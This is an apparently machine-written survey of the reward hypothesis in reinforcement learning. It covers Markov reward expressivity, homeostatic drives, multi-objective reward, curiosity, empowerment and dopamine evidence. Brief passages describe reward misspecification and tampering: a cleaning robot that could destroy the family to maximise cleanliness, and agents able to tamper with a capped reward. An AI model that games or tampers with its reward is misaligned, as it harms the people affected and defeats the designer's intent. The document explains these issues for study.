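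One of their examples, which Glukhov (2022) quotes at length in *Reward is not enough*, is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. The robot needs perception to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, memory to find them, motor control to handle them, language to predict a mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. They conclude that a "behaviour that maximises cleanliness must therefore yield all these abilities". They likewise explain language as producing complex sequences of actions, such as sentences, to influence other agents. On this view, a simple reward can require many abilities if the environment is complex enough.

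The argument describes what a robot would need to maximise cleanliness. It does not show that trial and error would produce such a robot in a reasonable time.

Glukhov objects that a robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such a robot would still need perception and planning, so the example is weak evidence against reward as a source of intelligence. It does show that a reward for cleanliness does not express what the designer wants. Glukhov adds that a designer can build the missing rules into the reward, but that the intelligence behind those rules then comes from a person rather than from the robot's pursuit of reward.

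Neither hypothesis implies the other. A robot might acquire every ability by maximising cleanliness even if some other goals had no matching reward. And every goal might have a matching reward that no practical learning algorithm could maximise.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues ask exactly which goals the reward hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used four of these conditions in the 1940s to derive utility functions, and the fifth concerns time. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary from step to step.

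Completeness means that for any two options, one is better or both are equally good. People who consider some values incommensurable reject this. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, as pairs that may have no common measure. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between the walk and the breakfast should choose the walk if it comes with an extra euro, while someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference.

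A defender of using a single reward number can reply that options become comparable once the purpose is clear. The philosopher Ruth Chang notes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball without being greater in some respect, such as length or weight. A designer can also choose a reward that matches every comparison they are willing to make and fill in the rest arbitrarily. This gives the agent something to maximise, but the reward contains judgements the designer never made.

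Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose someone compares flats by rent, size and commute, and prefers whichever flat wins on two of the three:

| | Rent | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Flat B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Flat C | Middle | Worst | Best |

If someone prefers flat B to flat A, C to B, and A to C, no assignment of numbers to the flats can reproduce those preferences. Bowling and colleagues answer that no coherent goal involves cyclical preferences.

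Independence means that a preference between A and B does not change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. A goal that constrains an average can violate it. Suppose a delivery robot has to earn as much as possible without losing charge on average. Route A earns 1 and leaves the charge unchanged. Route B earns 3 but uses one unit of charge, so it breaks the constraint and A is better. Now suppose the robot goes to a charger half the time, where it earns nothing and gains one unit. If it takes B the rest of the time, it earns 1.5 on average and its charge holds steady. If it takes A instead, it earns only 0.5 on average, so B is now better.

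A reward could give each unit of charge a fixed weight. If the weight is above 2, A is better with or without the coin toss, and if it is below 2, B is better in both cases. No fixed weight produces both of the robot's preferences. Bowling and colleagues respond that constrained goals of this kind do not always fit their definition of a goal. Such goals matter for living things because *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives often set minimum requirements instead of quantities to maximise.

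People also violate independence when they choose between gambles. In the economist Maurice Allais's problem, many prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice each time. Bowling and colleagues respond to such findings by distinguishing a goal from people's behaviour in pursuing it. This defends the hypothesis, but only for goals that satisfy independence.

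Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Absolute priorities violate this. A company that puts safety before any amount of profit would not accept even a tiny chance of a fatal accident to earn more. The usual reply is that people accept tiny risks for small gains whenever they cross a road to buy something, so a large but finite weight on safety describes them better.

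A designer can also approximate a true priority with a large weight, but has to know how large to make it. If profit can vary by 10,000 euros and the agent should not accept even a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of an accident, the penalty for an accident has to exceed 10 billion euros.

The condition on time is called temporal γ-indifference. Let u be the utility of a history, and let t be a step that comes before either of two possible continuations, A and B. The condition is then

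u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. An earlier step may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, but it may not reverse their order. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) stands for the utility of the step t alone, the equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This is the familiar return, a reward now plus a discounted future.

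A person who wants a different lunch every day violates the condition. Having soup yesterday makes them prefer a sandwich to soup today, and having a sandwich yesterday reverses that preference, which cannot happen if γ(t) is 0 or more. The defender answers that the situation needs a fuller description. If today's observation includes yesterday's lunch, a reward for eating something different expresses the goal.

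### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, began with the task and looked for a reward to match. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. She can describe it in three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value than every other policy;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
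- a ranking of trajectories, such as reaching the goal within thirty steps or at least a halfway point within twenty.

They prove that for each kind of description there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward works. In a web article with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Alice does not mind whether the robot goes all the way round clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already moving, which cannot be determined from its position alone.

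The proof is short for a smaller example, in which an agent alternates between two states and can take action 1 or 2 in each. Alice wants it to take a different action in each state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ those in the second. Over one round, the two acceptable policies earn x₁ + γy₂ and x₂ + γy₁, while the other two earn x₁ + γy₁ and x₂ + γy₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the other two.

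The result depends on what Alice asks for. Suppose she instead accepts any policy that takes action 1 at least once. A reward of 1 for action 1 makes all three acceptable policies better than the fourth. But if she requires the three to be equally good, any reward that makes them so also makes the fourth equally good.

Reward's failure to express a preference is less troubling when the preference concerns a state that the agent never reaches. Alice may care what the agent would do there, but no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from their definition of a goal, because both policies lead to the same experience.

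For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. It calculates how often each acceptable policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that state.
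2. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. It requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and all the neighbouring policies to be worse by at least ε.
4. It uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

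The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards can be any real numbers. If Alice may use only a fixed, finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. She also has to know the environment, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to test random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore extend beyond a few contrived examples, although designers' actual goals are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies.

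Choosing evenly at random is another simple goal that no Markov reward can single out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The random policy's value is the average of the three moves' values, so it cannot exceed the largest. Always playing the most valuable move is therefore better than mixing, or just as good if all three are worth the same. The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic makes equal mixing uniquely best when the moves are worth the same, but it rewards the policy's randomness, which cannot be determined from a single move.

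### Richer states and what they cost

Many of these tasks become expressible if the state records more of the past. The robot on the grid needs to remember only the direction of its first move. A penalty for every step in the other direction then expresses the task. Other goals need a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through several stages and gives a different reward in each.

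With unlimited memory, every goal that meets the first four conditions has a matching reward, so the condition on time is unnecessary. The designer sets the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the whole history. These rewards add up to the utility of the final history because the intermediate utilities cancel, as the potentials in reward shaping do along an episode.

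Adding memory to the state gives the agent more to learn. Remembering one direction doubles the number of states, which doubles the amount of data needed according to the standard bounds for Q-learning. Remembering everything soon becomes impossible. If ten combinations of observation and action are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ different histories of 20 steps, and the agent will almost never see the same one twice. If the designer keeps the record but hides it from the agent, the same action can earn different rewards in situations that look identical to the agent, because it lacks the information that explains the difference.

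Researchers have therefore developed other ways to state goals, such as linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A designer can specify that a robot should eventually reach a goal, then rank policies by their probability of success. A discounted reward at the goal can give a different ranking, as it did for the robot that risked a trap to save time. Removing the discount fixes that case, but some logical goals are harder to translate into rewards.

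Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives. Some can express everything the others can, but the researchers suspect that none of these more expressive methods is practical to optimise in general. Among the more practical methods, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly distinguish what a goal language can express from how easily an agent can compute with it. Markov rewards remain standard partly because they work with the Bellman equation.

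### Risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies as the designer would, which is stricter than requiring only that it identify the best policy. They find that one reward can replace several only when the designer's ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards, and that a single reward also cannot express most goals involving risk or possibility.

A risk-averse designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists describe this preference with a utility function that flattens as the total grows. If utility is the square root of total income, the first 100 euros add 10 units of utility and the next 100 add only 4.1. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, because the designer is maximising average utility. But they violate the condition on time, because the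 value of the next 100 euros depends on what the agent has already earned.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, the return from one is a positive multiple of the return from the other, plus a constant. The returns from one Markov reward therefore cannot be the square roots or logarithms of the returns from another. The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including ones a particular environment rules out. In an environment where each state can be reached by only one path, the state shows which path was taken, so a designer who knows the environment can build in any attitude to risk. The same reward might produce different behaviour in another environment.

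The best policy may need memory. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total, minus a penalty for its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the first reward to the state solves the problem.

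Some goals concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent never has to return, but it must keep the option. Suppose a robot goes through a door that locks behind it in one building but not in another. Going through breaks the instruction only where the door locks, so the right reward depends on how the building works.

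A designer who knows the building can list the states from which the robot cannot get back and penalise entering them. Such a reward exists for any known environment. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task is only superficially modal. Skalse and Abate consider the list a poor solution, because reinforcement learning is meant to let agents learn in environments nobody has mapped. They sketch, but did not test, an alternative in which the agent learns a second value function for returning to the start and receives less reward for its main task when that value is low.

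### When every behaviour maximises some reward

If a task is defined as a single desired policy, it is easy to express with a reward. For any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 whenever the agent follows it and 0 otherwise makes that policy optimal. For example, a robot that drives in circles maximises a reward for driving in circles. Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" under this definition, which is one reason they use rankings instead.

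Saying that an agent maximises some reward therefore explains nothing about a deterministic policy unless the reward is specified independently of the agent's behaviour. If the reward can depend on the whole history, the claim rules out even less, because it then also fits any deterministic policy that uses memory. A policy can fit the claim whether or not the agent wants reward.

A change in the environment can show whether a reward that fits an agent's behaviour also explains it. In the A/B task, an agent that chooses B might be maximising the original rewards of 1 for A and 2 in the middle state, or it might equally be maximising a reward of 1 for taking B. Both accounts fit its behaviour perfectly. If the reward in the middle state falls to 1, B is worth only 0.9 under the original rewards. An agent maximising those rewards should then switch to A once it has learned of the change, while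 one maximising the reward for taking B should stay with B.

The reward hypothesis is a substantial claim, since some preferences fail the conditions on rankings. The objection does less damage to this hypothesis, which starts from a goal that somebody already has, than to the attempt to explain intelligence through reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) accuses Silver and colleagues of reporting only evidence that agrees with their hypothesis about intelligence, without considering other explanations.

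If income is the only reward, the theory predicts that people will not choose crime when legal work would earn them more. Glukhov considers this prediction false, because many criminals earn less over a lifetime than they could have earned legally. An entrepreneur's expected income from innovation may also be close to zero or negative. A defender of the theory can add a sense of calling or personal fulfilment to the entrepreneur's reward until the choice looks optimal. Glukhov's economic examples therefore count against income as the only reward, but they cannot refute the claim that some reward explains these choices. To make that claim testable, its defender has to measure calling or fulfilment before seeing what the entrepreneur does.

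## Several drives in one agent

In drive theories, reward is calculated from the state of the body, such as an animal's temperature or blood sugar, which a researcher can measure before the animal acts. These theories must also explain how an agent with several needs chooses one action.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their drives, such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. Each regulated quantity has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the level at which the body works best. The drive is the overall distance from the set points:

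D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The settings n and m determine how the separate deficits combine into the drive. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is short of 4 units of food and 3 of water, so its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. One unit of food lowers the drive to √(9 + 9), or about 4.24, and gives a reward of 0.76. If the animal is short of only 1 unit of food and still 3 of water, the same unit lowers the drive from 3.16 to 3 and gives a reward of 0.16.

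The reward for food also depends on the animal's other needs. If an animal has a food deficit of 4, a unit of food gives a reward of 1 when it isn't thirsty, 0.76 when it lacks 3 units of water and 0.40 when it lacks 8. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

When food is the only need, the straight-line distance gives a reward of 1 for each unit of food, however hungry the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by choosing n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit, so a unit of food earns 7 at a deficit of 4 and 1 at a deficit of 1. The animal also becomes risk-averse. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed 2 units earn 12, while a 50% chance of 4 units earns 8 on average. Eating too much earns a negative reward. For example, 3 units at a deficit of 1 leave a surplus of 2 and earn −3.

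The same food can earn an agent different rewards at different times, depending on its internal levels. The reward is still Markov as long as the agent's state includes those levels. Similarly, a reward can favor variety in meals if the state records what the agent had for lunch yesterday.

### Why this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of drives. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the return is

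(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change the starting drive D₀, so it can increase the return only by lowering the discounted sum of later drives. At γ = 0.9, a drive that falls from 5 to 2 to 0 gives a return of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, while one that falls from 5 to 4 to 0 gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6.

Without discounting, both paths earn 5, and so does a dangerous path on which drive rises from 5 to 50 before falling to 0. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable. That conclusion depends on defining reward as the fall in drive. An agent that instead received −D at every step would prefer the first path even without discounting.

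Their proof assumes that every path ends at the set point. The equation also holds if the path never ends and the drive stays bounded. If the path stops elsewhere, the final drive counts as if it lasted forever. An agent whose drive can only rise would then do best to end the episode early, so a designer may need a separate penalty for death.

The review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, mentions a link with potential-based shaping. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward is Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, and the fall in drive splits into two parts:

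Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The second part is a small penalty for any remaining drive, and this penalty alone determines which policy is best. The shaping reward makes learning easier because the animal receives most of the reward for a meal immediately.

Combining drives with reinforcement learning also solves some well-known problems with Hull's theory. Animals prepare for needs they don't yet have, and people work for money, which doesn't reduce any drive by itself. A learned value function can account for both, because value spreads backward from a meal to whatever predicts it.

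A third difficulty is that food injected into a vein is not rewarding, although it reduces the deficit. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from taste and smell, which provide an early estimate of how much the food will reduce the deficit. For very tasty foods, they add a constant T to the reward. If the drive is the squared deficit and each portion contains K units of nutrient, adding T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). With T = 2 and K = 1, the animal eats as if its set point were one unit higher. The constant can reproduce overeating, but it doesn't correspond to any bodily need, so the theory no longer derives all reward from the body's needs.

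An animal cannot learn by trying a lethal temperature that it is bad. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. Over a million trials it never got more than 40 units away, because each step away was punished, which made the next one less likely. This protection depends on small steps, so it would not help an animal at the edge of a cliff.

An agent's drive can also include another agent's needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulated agent that could either eat food or pass it to a partner who had no other source of food. The agent rarely shared when its drive depended only on its own energy, even if it could observe the partner's energy. It learned to share when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. If it could also observe the partner's energy, it passed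 food mainly when the partner needed it. Yoshida and Man set the weight of one half by hand, so the model doesn't explain why an animal would have such a weight.

### Whether one number can balance several needs

Silver and colleagues, who argued that reward is enough for intelligence, wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects that some compromises are not the best option under any weighted sum. Suppose an animal can choose 10 units of food and no water, 10 of water and no food, or 4 of each. If food has weight w and water 1 − w, the options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced option best.

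A nonlinear function can pick the balanced option. If utility equals the smaller of the two amounts, the options are worth 0, 0 and 4. The homeostatic drive works too. For an animal that needs 10 units of each, the remaining drive is 10 after either extreme option and about 8.5 after the balanced one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* accepts that several drives alone do not refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed drive function turns them into one number, and the state can include whatever changes their relative importance.

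The example also assumes that the animal chooses only once. If it can alternate between the extremes, it gets an average of 5 units of each per visit, more than the 4 it gets from the balanced option. The balanced option is better only if the animal's reserves don't last from one visit to the next.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They accept that the brain may have something like a common currency for food and water, but point out that the exchange rate between them changes with need. The homeostatic reward has this property. When the food deficit is 4 and the water deficit is 3, a small amount of food is worth 4/3 as much as the same amount of water. When the food deficit falls to 1, it is worth a third as much.

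They add that pain and hunger cannot share a signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a single drive can reflect this difference if an untreated injury raises it faster than a missed meal does. The two biological examples are evidence against fixed weights, but they don't rule out a single reward that depends on the animal's state.

Their practical argument is harder to answer, because designers often don't know the right trade-off in advance. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. The engineers who train it may not be the people who should decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, and the answer may change after the car is on the road. An agent trained only on the summed reward gets no information about how much each objective contributed, so it may need retraining when the weights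 on those objectives change.

Vamplew and colleagues recommend that the agent instead learn about each objective separately and compute a set of policies suited to different trade-offs. People still have to choose between the objectives, but they can select a policy, review the results and switch to another without retraining. The separate values also help investigators work out which trade-off led to a bad decision.

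*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to explain how animals adapt to hunger and thirst. Its model learns one value for food and another for water, then weights them by current need. Suppose a left lever has values of 10 for food and 0 for water, and a right lever has values of 0 and 8. A hungry animal that weights food at 1 and water at 0 picks the left lever. If it becomes thirsty and the weights switch, it immediately picks the right one. An agent with a single value for each lever, learned while hungry, would first have to learn that the right lever is now better.

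### One learner or a learner for each drive

Each value can also have its own learner. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared separate learners with a single learner in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. The agent saw its immediate surroundings and its four internal levels. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had a set point of 5.

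One agent had a single DQN, rewarded for reducing a drive that combined all four deviations. The other, a modular agent, had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one internal level. For each possible move, the modular agent added the four networks' Q-values, and it usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters and learned during a single run of 30,000 steps.

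The researchers varied the agents' initial period of random exploration from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved with more exploration, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that following one drive also provides exploration for the others. While hunger controls the agent, the thirst network learns from places it would not have led the agent to, and some of them may have water.

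In a second test, the researchers fixed one of the four internal levels at 20 halfway through the run. The single learner lost control of the other three and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

The reward formula may explain part of that difference. Both agents used n = 4 and m = 2. The fixed level is 15 above its set point, so it adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root in the combined drive. If one other level is off by 1 and the rest are correct, the single learner gets a reward of √50,626 − 225, or about 0.002, for correcting it, instead of the 1 it would get without the fixed level. In the modular agent, the network responsible for that level still gets 1. Rewarding the single learner with the sum of the four separate rewards would avoid this problem and make the comparison fairer.

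Adding up Q-values has a weakness of its own. Suppose an agent at a crossroads can go to food, go to water or wait. Either trip gives its learner a reward of 10 and ends the episode. If each learner uses ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.9, their values are:

| Action | Food learner | Water learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

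The agent waits forever because each learner values waiting as if its own best action will come next. A single learner would value waiting at 9 and leave at once. The modular agent can avoid the error if each learner estimates the value of what the whole agent will do. If the agent will go to food next, waiting is worth 9 to the food learner and nothing to the water learner.

At γ = 0.5, waiting only ties with the other actions in this example. Dulberg and colleagues used that discount factor, which gives an effective horizon of two steps, because it worked best for the single learner. Their results therefore provide little evidence about modular agents that have to plan far ahead.

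A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better with changing conditions. They also continued to meet their needs well as those needs grew in number. The paper attributes these advantages to the exploration and to more efficient representations.

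Modules can also help when danger makes drives conflict. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), a modular controller had the best average performance on a navigation task with predators, ahead of several centralised networks. The proposed reason is that learning to escape interferes less with learning to navigate. The experiments used only three or six random seeds, and they tested how to divide control, not how to divide the reward.

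### Two reward signals in a songbird

Song learning in birds is an argument for separate rewards even when an animal is learning only one skill. A young songbird has to improve its song, which an inborn mechanism in its brain can assess. It also has to decide how much time to spend practising instead of looking for food.

These two decisions need opposite signals. Suppose the assessment runs from 0 for a terrible song to 1 for a perfect one. To improve the song, the part of the brain that controls the singing muscles needs more reward for better notes. But practice is most useful to a bird that sings badly. If the assessment also rewarded the decision to practise, a beginner at 0.1 would stop practising for food worth 0.2, while an expert at 0.9 would continue. Reversing the signal would make the beginner practise, but it would also train the bird to sing badly.

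The solution is to send each part of the brain its own signal, and research on songbirds suggests that their brains do this. The part that controls the muscles then learns from the quality of the song, while the part that chooses the activity learns from how much room there is for improvement.

A single signal might still work. A bird that looked far enough ahead could learn that practice now leads to better songs later. Rewarding improvement instead of quality might also serve both purposes, since a beginner improves quickly and an expert hardly at all. But a young bird has limited time to discover the long-term benefits of practice. Separate signals build in that knowledge, much as a designer in the optimal reward problem chooses a training reward to make up for an agent's limits.

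Some parts of a brain may need to learn from something other than reward. If a frightening encounter with a spider changed every connection that contributed to the fright, a person might learn either to avoid spiders or not to notice them. Perception works better if it learns from its own mistakes. Vamplew and colleagues cite a brain model with separate dopamine signals for basic goals and for movements, and a third kind that corrects errors directly.

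### Curiosity as a reward

Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to extend their theory to novelty and social rewards, which have no obvious set point. Designers usually make an agent curious by adding a reward calculated from what it observes. The simplest method gives a bonus the first time the agent sees something. Another trains a model to predict the next observation and uses the model's error as the reward, so a room stops being rewarding once the model can predict what the agent will see there.

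An agent rewarded for prediction error can earn curiosity reward forever by watching something random. If a screen shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step, as 0 or 1, the best prediction is always 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. In the noisy TV experiment, researchers gave a curious agent a television and an action that changed the channel. Rewarding a decrease in prediction error avoids this problem, because the agent can't get better at predicting a fair coin.

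Another possible remedy is to limit the total reward, just as homeostatic rewards stop once the need is met. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents that received a capped reward for meeting internal needs, including a need to explore, and that could take an action to tamper with this reward. The best policy tampers once or twice per episode and still solves the task, but agents trained with PPO failed to learn it. So even when a cap can make the best policy behave well, a learning algorithm may not find that policy.

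Human curiosity is often a wish for one particular piece of information, such as how a stain in a detective story got on the wall. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) calls this specific curiosity. It ends once the reader finds out. The reader doesn't start the same book again, but may go back to the shop that sold it. The paper presents a simple agent that shows this pattern in a grid world. The agent pursues a temporary target until it reaches it, and learns to return to places where it became curious.

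The designer also has to decide how much curiosity should count against the task. The usual method adds the two rewards:

r = r(task) + β × r(curiosity)

Suppose an agent gets a task reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a curiosity reward of 1, weighted by β, for each new view. It has time either to reach the goal or to see 30 new views. Ignoring discounting, it skips the goal if β is above 1/30. Multiplying the task reward by ten raises this threshold to 1/3. Designers commonly choose β by trial and error, or lower it during training so that the agent explores first and concentrates on the task later.

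*Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2021) avoids the sum by treating curiosity, the pursuit of learning for its own sake, as a separate goal. The agent follows curiosity when information is worth more than reward and seeks reward otherwise. The paper proves that this rule is optimal for the problem it defines. The rule removes β from the formula, but the agent must still compare information with reward, so the units of each matter.

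### Empowerment as a reward

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. An agent has high empowerment in a state from which it can reliably bring about many different outcomes. If Z is the agent's choice of behaviour and S₊ the state that follows, the empowerment of a starting state is the largest possible value of

H(S₊) − H(S₊ | Z)

The first term is the variety of outcomes, measured in bits, and the second is the variety that remains once the behaviour is known. A robot that can move in four directions from the middle of a room has four possible outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

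A screen of random coin tosses adds no empowerment because the agent cannot affect it. A television with 64 channels and a working remote control provides 6 bits of empowerment, three times as much as the middle of the room. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an empowered agent might therefore get stuck on a switch with many settings, as a curious agent gets stuck on noise. Other agents can interrupt this behavior by making the outcome less predictable, but they can also create new attractions.

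Empowerment is hard to calculate because it depends on the best set of behaviours from every state. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, estimate it with two policies:

1. A skill policy receives a random code and learns to behave differently for each code. Its reward is high when a classifier can identify the code from the starting state and a later one.
2. The average value of these skills from a given state provides an approximate lower bound on its empowerment.
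3. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where many skills are available.

With eight equally likely codes, for example, the reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits for an outcome that reveals the code and 0 for one that reveals nothing about it. During training, the second policy moves the agent to a promising state, and the skill policy then tries a skill from there.

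Ji and colleagues tested the method in a version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, without any reward for the game's goals. After a billion training steps, agents completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier methods based on exploration rewards with the same training. The agents collected materials, made tools and fought or avoided enemies, and early in training they built shelters. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft more complex items.

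The designers still influenced what the agents did by choosing which variables counted. In Crafter, they measured control over the agent's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst, because control over health would include the ability to lower it. This choice probably helped the score, since many of the game's achievements involve obtaining or making items. In another test, a four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. The robot went to the middle of the arena when empowerment covered all the variables, including its joints, but went to the ball when only the ball's position counted.

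Empowerment can also organise groups. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to several agents and tested it on a pair joined by a tendon and on a simulated flock. The pair and the flock each developed a characteristic form of organisation.

### What calling curiosity a reward explains

Calling curiosity or empowerment a reward explains little if a researcher infers the reward from the behaviour, but a reward formula written in advance makes testable predictions. In a room with a screen of random noise and a working remote control, an agent rewarded for prediction error should watch the noise. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error should lose interest in both once it has learned how the remote works. An agent rewarded for empowerment should stay near the remote even after it can predict everything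 the remote does.

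## Evidence from the motivation of animals and people

The best evidence that animals learn from reward in the way reinforcement learning describes comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Many of these neurons send fibres to the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, including to a part of it called the nucleus accumbens.

### Dopamine neurons and the temporal-difference error

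Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped when the juice should have arrived.

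The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on:

| Event | Reward + next value − current value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |
| Light after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Juice after training | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Missing juice after training | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

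The neurons also reacted to timing. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, they responded to it again.

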